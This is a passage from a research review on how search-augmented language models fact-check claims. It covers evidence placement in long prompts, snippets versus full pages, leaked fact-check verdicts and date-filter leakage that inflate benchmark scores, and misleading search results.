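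They then placed the same gold evidence at eleven positions inside filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, for a total length of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on FEVEROUS was 0.62 from the claim alone and 0.82 with just the evidence. With filler, it was 0.69 to 0.75 when the evidence came first, 0.52 to 0.63 when it was in the middle, and 0.67 to 0.76 when it came last.

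The losses were largest on ClimateFEVER. The table shows accuracy when the evidence was 80% of the way through the prompt. The last two columns give the best and worst results across the four prompt lengths.

| Model | Claim-only | Evidence without filler | With filler, best length | With filler, worst length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
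| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Every model did worse than with the claim alone, even at its best prompt length and with the correct evidence in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B lost at least 31 percentage points. An accuracy of 0.33 is well below the 0.50 expected from a coin toss. The recall figures imply that about 28% of the claims had the rarer label, so a model that always chose that label would score about 0.28. The filler may therefore have pushed the smaller Qwen models towards one answer rather than making their verdicts random.

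Bernardelle and colleagues describe Qwen3-32B as the most stable model and report that its average accuracy stayed above the claim-only level at every position and length. However, its results differed widely between datasets. With the evidence at the 80% position, it scored between 0.73 and 0.82 on FEVEROUS but at most 0.57 on HOVER. Its claim-only score was 0.64 on both.

Longer prompts usually lowered accuracy, but not steadily. Both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The study didn't test filler without evidence, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the added text itself and how much from the models' failure to find or use the evidence.

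Ten search snippets are normally much shorter than 2,000 tokens, so these losses matter more for systems that add whole pages. But even in a shorter prompt, search results about the same people and events as the claim may be harder for a model to ignore than an article about llamas, which is clearly irrelevant to nearly every claim.

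## Answering from snippets compared with reading the pages

Snippets keep a prompt short by leaving out almost all of each page, and a model has to take further steps to read the rest. OpenAI's web search tool, for example, has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it, so a model can cite a page it never opened.

### How a search engine makes a snippet

The Stanford NLP Group describes two kinds of snippet in its textbook on information retrieval. A static snippet is the same for every query, for instance the first 50 words of the page. To make a dynamic snippet, the search engine scans its saved copy of the page for the query words and extracts one or more short passages around them, preferring places where several of the words occur together.

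According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google takes snippets mainly from the part of the page that best relates to the search, so one page can have different snippets for different queries. Google sometimes uses the site owner's summary of the page instead, and it shortens snippets to fit the screen.

A snippet can easily omit an article's date, because the date may be at the top of the page while the matching words are far below. Google suggests that news sites put the date and author in their page summaries, since the snippet might not show them otherwise. The search engine's saved copy may also be older than the live page. A snippet that ends too early can omit a qualification, such as the words "in mice" after a claim that a drug halved the number of deaths.

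A snippet can also leave out the sentence that shows whether the claim is true. The query usually repeats the claim's wording, so the snippet tends to contain text that resembles the claim and may miss a refutation that uses different words. Some search engines save only the beginning of a long page, perhaps the first 10,000 characters, so their snippets can't include anything after that.

*Give Me More Details* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a false claim about mRNA vaccines from Arabic social media. The snippets made it look true because they left out the information about deaths after vaccination. The full page said that nobody had reported any deaths in the trials or in countries that had been vaccinating for over three months.

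### Missing content and surplus content

Early researchers had practical reasons for using snippets. Gupta and Srikumar's model, mBERT, could read only 512 tokens at a time. Augenstein and colleagues wanted to avoid long documents, tables, PDF files and images, and expected a snippet to summarise the most relevant part of a page. But when Gupta and Srikumar read the results for 100 Hindi claims, they judged that full pages would have settled 83% of them, far more than the snippets did.

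Hu, Guo and colleagues repeated this check with 100 X-Fact claims translated into English. One group of students saw each claim with its correct label and marked whether the evidence was sufficient and relevant. Another group had to work out the label from the evidence.

| | Snippets | Full pages |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information to judge the claim | 46% | 82% |
| Irrelevant material | 37% | 78% |
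| Accuracy of people's verdicts | 40% | 71% |

People with snippets were 40% accurate, which is better than random guessing among X-Fact's seven labels. But about 39% of the claims in X-Fact's main test set are rated False. If the sample had a similar mix, always answering "false" would have been almost as accurate.

The two figures for irrelevant material may not be based on the same standard. The paper describes the 37% as snippets that contain irrelevant information and the 78% as pages not directly related to the claim.

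Snippets can lead to errors because they often leave out the deciding sentence. Full pages usually include it, but the reader can miss it among irrelevant text. Small trained models had the same difficulty. The table shows their F1 scores on X-Fact, with Gupta and Srikumar's claim-only result for comparison. SCALE is Hu, Guo and colleagues' own method, which learns to pick out useful sentences while it learns to judge claims.

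| Input | Familiar sites | New sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only | 38.2 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Snippets | 38.9 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Snippets and six neighbouring sentences | 41.7 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| Full pages | 44.0 | 21.5 | 21.8 |
| Snippets, with SCALE | 40.9 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Full pages, with SCALE | 46.0 | 23.8 | 24.4 |

Reading full pages instead of snippets raised the score by about five points in every column. Hu, Guo and colleagues also tested a second dataset, in English, and removed all results from fact-checking sites. Full pages still raised SCALE's score from 38.1 to 44.9, so verdicts published on those sites can't explain the gain.

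The best version of SCALE kept about 12 sentences (191 tokens) on average, roughly as much text as five snippets. Removing the limit on the number of sentences lowered F1 from 46.0 to 45.0. The advantage of full pages seems to have come more from better sentences than from a longer input.

Simpler methods were poor at finding those sentences. One method, which combined word overlap with similarity of meaning, found only 10% of the sentences that people had marked as evidence when it kept five sentences, and 23% of its choices were useful. When it kept fifteen, it found 53% of the evidence, but 12% of its choices were useful. The model's F1 barely changed, at 43.0 with five sentences and 42.2 with fifteen.

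Current language models can read far more than 512 tokens, but they don't always do so. In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models links to three research papers and a claim about each. A response failed if any of the three verdicts was wrong or missing. In the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, GPT-4o failed 18% of the time, GPT-5 12% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14%. When the researchers supplied the full text of the papers through the API, the failure rates were 3%, 1% and 3%.

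Wu and colleagues observed that the web versions often stopped after the abstract and also drew on many sources besides the three papers, so their responses left out some content and added surplus content. The web versions may also differ from the API in other settings, so access to the full text may not explain the whole difference.

Giving a model the whole text can also make its results worse. *EpiLens* (2026) describes a system that extracts information from epidemiology papers. When identifying whether a paper's data were accessible, the system scored 0.539 with 15 selected passages and 0.410 with the whole text. The other three such comparisons showed no clear difference.

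Some search services now offer more text than a snippet without returning the whole page. Brave's *Service APIs* include an ordinary search that returns one snippet per result and up to five extra excerpts on request. In February 2026, Brave launched a separate service for language models. It returns relevant passages from the pages, by default up to about 8,000 tokens per search, with each page's date where known.

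### Models that choose when to open a page

*Retrieved but Not Read* examines how often newer models look beyond the snippets. It uses 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by the tested models' developers. The facts include athletes' transfers, company revenues, deaths and new warnings on drug labels. The models judged claims that gave either the old or the current value, and also answered open questions and other kinds of prompt.

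For 223 of the facts, the researchers saved a list of ten search results and gave the same list to seven model configurations, which could open up to five pages. Every list included a page with the current answer, which the researchers added for the 62 facts where the search had missed it.

| Model | Claim-check accuracy, without → with search | Episodes with no page opened |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% → 93.1% | 2.6% |
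| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% → 92.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% → 89.6% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% → 93.8% | 13.4% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 47.6% → 77.5% | 56.5% |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7% → 77.2% | 64.6% |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4% → 85.4% | 76.0% |

The accuracy figures leave out claims that a model marked as unverified, so they understate how much search helped. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, gave 104 correct verdicts without search and 361 with it.

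The three configurations that opened the fewest pages were also the least accurate with search. Across all models and prompt types, the answer was outdated in 6.4% of the episodes where the model relied on snippets alone (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% of those where it opened a page and cited it (8 of 632). The cited page also contradicted the answer more often in snippet-only episodes (6.4%) than in episodes where the model had opened the page it cited (2.3%).

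This comparison is observational, because the models chose when to open a page. Weaker models may both read less and make more mistakes for other reasons. The share of outdated answers also varies by topic. Among the open models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about sports were outdated, and sports accounted for 53 of the 87 outdated snippet-only answers. Excluding sports, about 3% of snippet-only answers were outdated.

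Sports results were difficult because the snippets often contained both the old and the new answer. The table shows how many lists had each answer in at least one snippet, before the researchers added any missing pages.

| Subject | Current value | Outdated value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91% | 53% |
| Company revenue and listings | 90% | 44% |
| Athletes' transfers | 72% | 70% |
| Changes of senior company officers | 69% | 62% |
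| Classification of chemicals as carcinogens | 50% | 13% |
| Drug labels | 8% | 0% |

A model could usually find a company's latest revenue in the search snippets without opening any pages. For drug labels, the snippets almost never contained the new wording, so a correct answer from snippets alone would have depended on luck or general medical knowledge.

A model can read fewer pages and still be more accurate. When GPT-5.6 Luna used OpenAI's search tool, it opened no page in 53.6% of episodes and got 97.5% of claim checks right. With the saved lists, it opened a page in about 90% of episodes and scored 89.6%. The two conditions differ in more than the amount of reading, because OpenAI's tool returned an average of 23 results per search and its results depended on Luna's queries.

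### A search that missed the new chief executive

Several weaknesses combined in one of Luna's errors with OpenAI's search tool. Luna had to judge whether "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate, and the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna searched once, with the query "site:paypal.com Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". It received 18 results, opened none and answered that the claim was accurate, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website.

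The claim was months out of date. PayPal (2026) had announced on 3 February that Enrique Lores would replace Chriss as chief executive on 1 March, and that the chief financial officer would fill the role until then.

The query made the mistake likely. It included Chriss's name, which favours pages that describe him as chief executive. It also limited the search to paypal.com, but PayPal had published the announcement on paypal-corp.com. Opening the cited article might have shown Luna that it was old, but might not have shown who had taken over. A second search for PayPal's current chief executive, without naming a person or limiting it to one website, would have been more likely to find the announcement.

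### Putting the page directly in the prompt

*Retrieved but Not Read* also includes an experiment in which the researchers, not the models, chose what the models read. All 50 claims named an athlete's former club as the current one, so the correct verdict was always "inaccurate". The table shows how often three models wrongly accepted these claims.

| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
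|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| List of search results, with the option to open pages | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma-4-31b made 14 errors when given the list of search results, all without opening a page. It made none of these errors when the page was in the prompt. This is stronger evidence for the value of reading than the comparison of episodes, because the claims and the model stayed the same. However, supplying the page also removed the competing search results and the need to choose among them, so reading alone may not explain the whole improvement.

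Qwen3-8b did much worse with search results than with no evidence. It probably had no information about the transfers, but a model that rejects or declines to judge unfamiliar claims does well without evidence when every claim is false. The search results gave it apparent support for the old club. Its remaining errors with the Wikipedia page show that a model can have the right page and still not use the right passage, as Niwa and colleagues also found.

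Snippets still help in deciding which pages to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) tested a search agent that could see a list of document sections and choose which to fetch. Removing the 25-token snippet for each section lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three collections, although the agent could still fetch the same text. The agent made more model calls without the snippets, but this didn't make up for the loss.

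### Old knowledge and new evidence

*Retrieved but Not Read* examined the internals of three open models to find out why a model may keep an outdated answer even when its prompt includes the current page. Each prompt began with a short fact sheet that gave a player's former club as the current one. A second version of each prompt added the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page.

The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which turns the model's activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. This gives an approximate view of which answer is ahead at that point. They measured how much the page changed the score of each club:

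Δ_new = new club's score with the page − new club's score without it

Δ_old = old club's score with the page − old club's score without it

In one case, the footballer Anthony Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. At layer 35 of qwen3-8b, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model correctly answered Barcelona. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

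The page usually had some effect even when the final answer was wrong. In qwen3-8b's correct cases, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.5 and lowered the old club's by 7.4. In the failed cases, the changes were only 3.4 and 2.4. The new club often moved ahead in the upper layers of qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, but the old club regained the lead in the last few layers. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club was ahead throughout the upper layers, and the page hardly lowered its score.

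These measurements show when the old answer regains the lead but not why. The fact sheet in the prompt named the old club, so the models may have been following it as well as their parametric knowledge. Gemma's pattern is based on only nine failures.

Another test checked whether models lose track of the question while reading. The models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. The researchers reran the 157 failed checks, repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. The models corrected 41 of them, though gemma-4-31b without reasoning corrected only one of its 22. Because the researchers reran only the failures, some of the 41 might have been corrected on any second attempt, even without the repeated prompt.

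Larger models also have trouble with conflicting evidence. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 open questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%.

They then traced the errors of these two models, the best in the test. For each error, they asked the question again with only the pages needed to answer it. If the model now answered correctly, they added the other search results. A wrong answer then meant that the extra results had misled the model. Such distraction was the main cause of errors, ahead of not finding the right page. In earlier tests with weaker search methods, more of the errors came from retrieval, so the main cause may shift as search improves.

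Telling a model to trust the newest page would not solve this. Hu, Singh and colleagues found that the rule works on two existing benchmarks because nearly all the misleading pages in those benchmarks are older than the correct one. On the open web, a newer page may answer a slightly different question. If a claim is about a world record, for example, a recent article about the United States record can look like an update.

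## When the search results contain a published fact-check

Most of the real-world claims in these tests come from fact-checking sites, so a verdict on each one is already online. A search can return that verdict, and a model can copy it without weighing any evidence. Search will therefore look better in these tests than it would on claims that nobody has checked.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*. In October 2016, a conference speaker said that emergency-room visits for salmonella and similar illnesses had spiked after San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. The search returned a 2013 *HuffPost* article about a study that reported a 46% rise in deaths from foodborne illness after the ban. It also returned a newspaper article, published a month after the claim, that questioned the study's methods and gave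 a rating of Mostly False.

The second article contains a leaked verdict, meaning text that reveals a fact-checker's conclusion on the same claim. Someone checking the claim on the day could have found the first article, which seems to support the claim, but not the second. The leak came from an ordinary newspaper, so blocking PolitiFact's site would not have removed it.

### Looking up a PolitiFact verdict

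In *Large language models require curated context for reliable political fact-checking*, DeVerna and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The models had to pick which of six ratings PolitiFact gave each claim or answer "not enough information". Given only the claim and its source, the standard models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did little better.

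The search version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the standard version, and the search version of GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher. The two Gemini models with search did worse than their standard versions. They may have made little use of the search results, since Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 answers and the other model included none.

GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44%. About 64% of their answers contained a link, so roughly seven in ten of those linked to the article that contains the reference verdict. The verdict may have leaked into a larger share of answers, because a model can read a page without citing it.

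Tests that removed fact-checking sites found no gain close to 0.50. Quelle and Bovet's GPT-4 became slightly less accurate on the six ratings when it could search, and the Llama models that Sahitaj and colleagues tested gained less than 5 points on five ratings. The models and search tools differ, but leaked verdicts are the most likely reason for such a wide gap. The exact rating is hard to match without seeing the published verdict, because the line between False and Mostly False is an editorial judgement.

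DeVerna and colleagues also built their own searchable collection of summaries of about 24,500 PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 wrote each one-paragraph summary, and the researchers added PolitiFact's verdict at the end. For each claim, the system put the three, six or nine closest summaries in the prompt. GPT-4o's macro-F1 reached 0.90 with the summaries. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a score of 0.27 without them.

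This experiment measures how well models look up a published verdict more than how well they verify a claim. The top three results included the summary of PolitiFact's article on the same claim for 96% of the claims. A program that recognised this summary and copied its label would have been right just as often, so even the best model probably missed some verdicts that were in its prompt. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 0.26 from the same summaries.

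DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, rather than by how they reason about it. Their results show that a capable model can usually report a verdict it has been given, but not that it could have reached the same verdict from the laws, statistics and interviews that PolitiFact's journalists started with.

### When lookup is worth having

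Looking up a published fact-check is still useful when false claims recur. If a rumour that a fact-checker refuted last year starts to spread again, a system that finds the old article can answer quickly and show its source. Rothermel and colleagues also note that equivalent claims appear in several languages, so an article in one language could help people who see the claim in another.

A lookup system has to recognise when two claims are the same. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, by Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), gives two claims about Barack Obama's economic stimulus. One said he had promised to keep unemployment under 8%, and the other said he had promised it would fall to 5.7% or 6%. A search could confuse these similar claims, but a verdict on one doesn't settle the other. DeVerna and colleagues' collection covered nearly every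 claim they tested, so their scores don't measure how often a model copies the verdict from a similar claim when the right article is missing.

Verdicts can also go out of date. Glockner and colleagues mention a claim that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter 2018. A fact-checker refuted it on 5 April, and she gave birth on 12 April. After that, a lookup system that returned only the label "false" would mislead anyone asking whether the baby had arrived. Showing the date and the article along with the verdict would reduce this risk.

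### Snippets without the claim

Researchers found signs of leaked verdicts before large language models became common. One way to look for them is an evidence-only baseline, in which a classifier receives the search snippets but not the claim. A system that works by comparing the claim with the evidence should be nearly useless without the claim. For example, if a search returned the same pages for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat", a classifier that received only those pages would have to give both claims the same verdict.

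Hansen and colleagues ran this test with BERT (whose PolitiFact scores appeared earlier), a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word). The table shows their macro-F1 scores on PolitiFact and Snopes claims.

| Site and classifier | Claim-only | Snippets only | Claim and snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes, random forest | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
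| Snopes, LSTM | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Snopes, BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| PolitiFact, random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| PolitiFact, LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| PolitiFact, BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

Snippets alone scored highest or tied for highest in five of the six rows. Most of the differences from the last column are tiny, and leaving the claim out clearly helped only BERT on PolitiFact. Including the claim should have helped a great deal, but it barely did. Hansen and colleagues concluded that something in the snippets reveals the verdict.

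In a follow-up study, *Automatic Fake News Detection: Are current models "fact-checking" or "gut-checking"?*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) suggested that the giveaway might be emotional or sensational writing. They kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the text and retrained BERT to choose among three labels. On Snopes claims, macro-F1 with the claim and snippets rose from 0.295 to 0.340. This combined input had scored 0.003 lower than snippets alone but now scored 0.046 higher, so adding the claim now helped.

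On PolitiFact claims, snippets alone still scored higher after every change that Kelk and colleagues tried. Their best PolitiFact score, 0.318, came from a version of BERT that also received a measure of how strongly the words express emotions such as anger and fear. Emotion seems to help predict the label, but it can't easily explain why the claim remained unnecessary. Leaked verdicts could explain it, because the filter would keep nouns, adjectives and verbs such as "hoax", "false" and "debunked".

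Glockner and colleagues searched the snippets of about 16,000 false or misleading MultiFC claims for signs of a leaked verdict, such as links to fact-checking sites or the words "hoax", "rumor" and "Snopes". About 70% of the claims had at least one match. The researchers then read samples by hand and found a leak for 97 of 100 claims with a match and 32 of 100 claims without one. At these rates, roughly 77% of all the claims would have a leaked verdict in their snippets.

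Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT on the snippets and scored it separately on test claims with and without detected leaks. On PolitiFact claims, macro-F1 from snippets alone was 59.7 with leaks and 22.1 without. With six labels of similar size, 22.1 is only slightly better than guessing. Because the two groups contain different claims, they also tested the same classifier on claims that had both leaked and unleaked snippets, using each kind in turn. The leaked snippets roughly doubled almost every score.

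On Snopes, the effect of leaks depends on the metric. Accuracy from snippets alone was 67.6% with leaks and 53.7% without, but macro-F1 was slightly lower with leaks (28.7 against 30.2). Most Snopes claims are false, and the classifier had learned to predict "false" when the snippets contained signs of a fact-check. This was usually right, but it led to more errors on the rarer labels.

### Why a new false claim may have no refutation

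Removing leaked verdicts often leaves little evidence against a false claim. Among the 100 claims without a detected leak, only 15 had a snippet that contradicted at least part of the claim without drawing on a fact-check. For 10 of those 15, the results also contained a leaked verdict that the automatic search for leaks had missed.

Glockner and colleagues argue that this shortage is normal for misinformation. One example is the false claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. If this were true, news organisations would probably report it. Since it is false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil found in shark livers.

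To see how common such cases are, they read how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims:

- 20 claims were impossible given other evidence, such as official statistics.
- 35 claims fell apart once the fact-checkers examined the reasoning or document behind them.
- 14 claims came from an unreliable source, such as a satirical article.
- 5 claims had no trustworthy evidence in their favour.
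- 1 claim rested on statements from experts.

By this count, searching for text that contradicts the claim would work for about a quarter of the claims. For 49 of the 75 (65%), the fact-checkers first had to learn where the claim came from. A system that searches for the claim's exact wording is unlikely to find that out, but a model that writes its own queries might, for instance by searching for the origin of the shark figure and then for the vaccines' ingredients.

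The shortage also affects how datasets are built. Glockner and colleagues reviewed ten datasets with real-world false claims and found none whose evidence was both sufficient to justify the verdict and free of leaks.

### Searching as if the fact-check did not exist

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of search depends on fact-checks and other pages published after the claim. They used 1,200 PolitiFact claims and kept 200 for testing. GPT-3.5 broke each claim into ten yes-or-no questions, and the system searched Bing for each question. It then selected the most relevant passages, had GPT-3.5 summarise them, and gave the claim and summaries to a classifier trained on PolitiFact's six ratings.

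Every condition blocked PolitiFact. Some conditions also blocked all other fact-checking sites, allowed only pages published before the claim, or did both. The table also includes a classifier that received the PolitiFact journalists' explanation with the verdict sentence removed.

| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-only | 25.5% | 27.5 |
| Search, only PolitiFact blocked | 49.0% | 48.5 |
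| Search, all fact-checking sites blocked | 33.5% | 33.9 |
| Search, only pages from before the claim | 33.5% | 38.0 |
| Search with both limits | 33.0% | 34.5 |
| PolitiFact's explanation | 57.5% | 57.8 |

With only PolitiFact blocked, search raised macro-F1 by 21 points. With both limits, the gain was 7 points, which was still statistically significant, but about two thirds of the apparent benefit had disappeared. On a second set of 200 claims, used to choose the best version of the classifier, search with both limits again raised macro-F1 by about 7 points, but raised accuracy by only 3.5 points.

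The results also show that blocking one site isn't enough to keep fact-checks out of the search results. PolitiFact was unavailable throughout, yet blocking the other fact-checking sites lowered macro-F1 by 14.6 points. Tian and colleagues blocked only PolitiFact and found that GPT-4-0125's performance fell only slightly, but their search results may have included other sites' fact-checks of the same claims.

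The smaller gain disappeared when Chen and colleagues searched for the claim itself instead of the ten questions. With both limits in place, accuracy was 24.5% and macro-F1 was 18.0, no better than when the model was given only the claim. Even with the questions, evidence was often missing. Human readers checked a sample of 50 claims and found only 14 for which the summaries at least partly answered every important question.

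### Newer tests and their cut-off dates

Later studies have adopted similar but not identical limits. Sahitaj and colleagues used filters against leaked verdicts, which left 667 of their 17,856 claims with no evidence. Niwa and colleagues took evidence only from preselected websites. *ClaimCheck* (2025) searches only for documents published before the claim. *RW-Post* (2026) excludes major fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the fact-check.

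A cut-off at the date of the claim suits a system that must answer as soon as someone makes the claim. A cut-off at the date of the fact-check also allows news coverage from the days or weeks in between, which is closer to what a journalist could have read. A system that performs poorly with the earlier cut-off could still be useful with the later one.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the effect of later evidence on Qwen3-14B, an open model. They used 2,513 AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted. The model received up to five pieces of evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had recorded, not live search results. They removed fact-checking sites and worked out publication dates from the web addresses and pages.

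Qwen3-14B was 75.3% accurate without evidence. The table shows its accuracy with only the evidence that could be dated to before the claim, and then with all the evidence.

| Claims | Number | Pre-claim evidence | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence datable to before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some evidence datable to before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All claims | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

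Pre-claim evidence raised accuracy by 2.9 points overall, although the prompts for the first group contained no evidence in that condition. If the model judged those claims as it did in the test without evidence, the whole gain came from the second group, where accuracy would have risen by about 6 points. Adding the later and undated evidence raised accuracy on these claims by another 3.1 points.

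For the first group, the remaining evidence added 9 points, but not all of that gain came from evidence published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan could find a trustworthy publication date for only about 40% of the evidence. They left out pages they couldn't date, some of which must have existed before the claim. The figures therefore probably understate what an early fact-checker could have used. But a real search would miss some of the evidence the annotators found.

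Claim-only scores can be inflated too, because the model may have memorised how a story turned out. In a second experiment, Lu and Setiawan replaced names, places and dates with placeholders. The share of true claims that Qwen3-14B correctly labelled true fell from 42% to 13%, but overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% because the model also labelled more of the false claims false. For example, it labelled the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine true with certainty, then labelled the version with placeholders false with equal certainty.

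Hiding the names also removes information that any fact-checker would need. To separate this effect from memory, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made. It recognised more true claims after the masking. This supports the memory explanation, but GPT-2-XL was less accurate than always answering "false", so its result is weak evidence of how a capable model without those memories would perform.

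Leaked verdicts inflate the score with search, while remembered outcomes inflate the score from the claim alone and leave fewer errors for search to fix. A test on old claims can therefore overstate or understate the value of search, depending on which effect is larger.

### Date filters that let later information through

Many tests rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well these filters work in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they set the filter to the day it opened and collected about 100 pages.

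With Google's filter, at least one page gave major information from after the cut-off for 71% of the questions, and at least one page revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. Several things can go wrong:

- A page may keep its original date after an update. A database of missile tests from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article may sit beside links to new ones. A 2016 article appeared with a notice about a missile launch in December 2023.
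- A page may give the wrong date. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

These rates would be lower for a system that reads only five or ten results, since one leaking page in a hundred was enough for a question to count. A language model did the scoring, and it matched human judgements exactly on 76% of a sample. Still, the leaks had a large effect on forecasts. On 93 questions with a leaking page, gpt-oss-120b had an average squared error of 0.24 when given clean pages, about the same as forecasting 50% every time, and 0.11 when given pages that leaked major information.

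Fact-checking tests can have the same problem. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims involving numbers. The search for evidence blocked more than 150 fact-checking sites and used a date filter. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4% of the evidence was dated after the claim, and that removing it did not change Qwen3-14B's accuracy. However, their check used publication dates, so it could have missed old pages that were later updated.

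A search can also return the test's own questions and answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) looks for this in medical question sets by checking for results from sites that host them. Many fact-checking datasets are also public, so a list of blocked sites should include their download sites. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved before the cut-off, which would avoid most of these leaks.

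### New claims with a date-limited search

VeriTaS addresses both remembered and leaked verdicts. Its newest claims are newer than the models' training data, and Rothermel and colleagues require every search to exclude sources published after the claim. The table adds results with search to the earlier claim-only scores. A lower mean squared error (MSE) is better.

| Model | Accuracy | MSE, true claims | MSE, false claims |
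|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% → 89.6% | 0.572 → 0.161 | 0.337 → 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% → 90.5% | 1.097 → 0.371 | 0.167 → 0.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% → 82.9% | 1.210 → 0.643 | 0.049 → 0.132 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% → 87.2% | 1.059 → 0.277 | 0.290 → 0.438 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% → 77.1% | 1.179 → 0.544 | 0.240 → 0.166 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% → 59.6% | 1.418 → 1.362 | 0.247 → 0.333 |
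| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 69.8% → 86.7% | 1.404 → 0.393 | 0.373 → 0.240 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% → 50.2% | 1.270 → 1.032 | 0.635 → 0.707 |

Search made all eight models more accurate, so its benefit doesn't depend entirely on published fact-checks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest accuracy gains, partly because their cautious ratings became firmer. But Claude Opus 4.6's overall squared error also fell by more than half, from 0.453 to 0.183, which firmer ratings alone can't explain. Search also helped on claims without images or videos, where Gemini 3 Flash's error fell from 0.625 to 0.158.

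Nearly all the improvement came on true claims. Error on true claims fell for every model, while error on false claims rose for five of the eight. This fits Glockner and colleagues' argument that a new false claim often has no refutation to find. Another possible reason is that the models tend to answer "false" without search, which keeps their error on false claims low. Evidence that weakens this tendency will reduce error on true claims but can increase it on false ones.

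The way VeriTaS gets its true claims may exaggerate the difference. Fact-checkers rarely publish articles about true claims, so language models wrote nearly all of those in VeriTaS by correcting false claims, using the fact-checkers' findings. Because a fact-checker has already documented what a corrected claim states, evidence for it may be easier to find than evidence for an ordinary true claim.

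## When the search results are false or misleading

Although a leaked verdict pushes a model towards the correct label, other search results can mislead it. These range from irrelevant articles to invented news, and they overturn the model's correct verdicts in different ways.

### How a bad result changes a correct verdict

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, sort unhelpful documents by whether they conflict with the correct verdict. With small changes, their categories give four types of bad result:

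- An irrelevant result neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Like random snippets, it can still lead a model to answer "false" or "not enough information".
- Conflicting results disagree with one another, so the model has to choose between them. In one example, GPT-4o called a true claim true after reading a supporting Reddit post, but called it false when a misleading post appeared alongside supporting ones.
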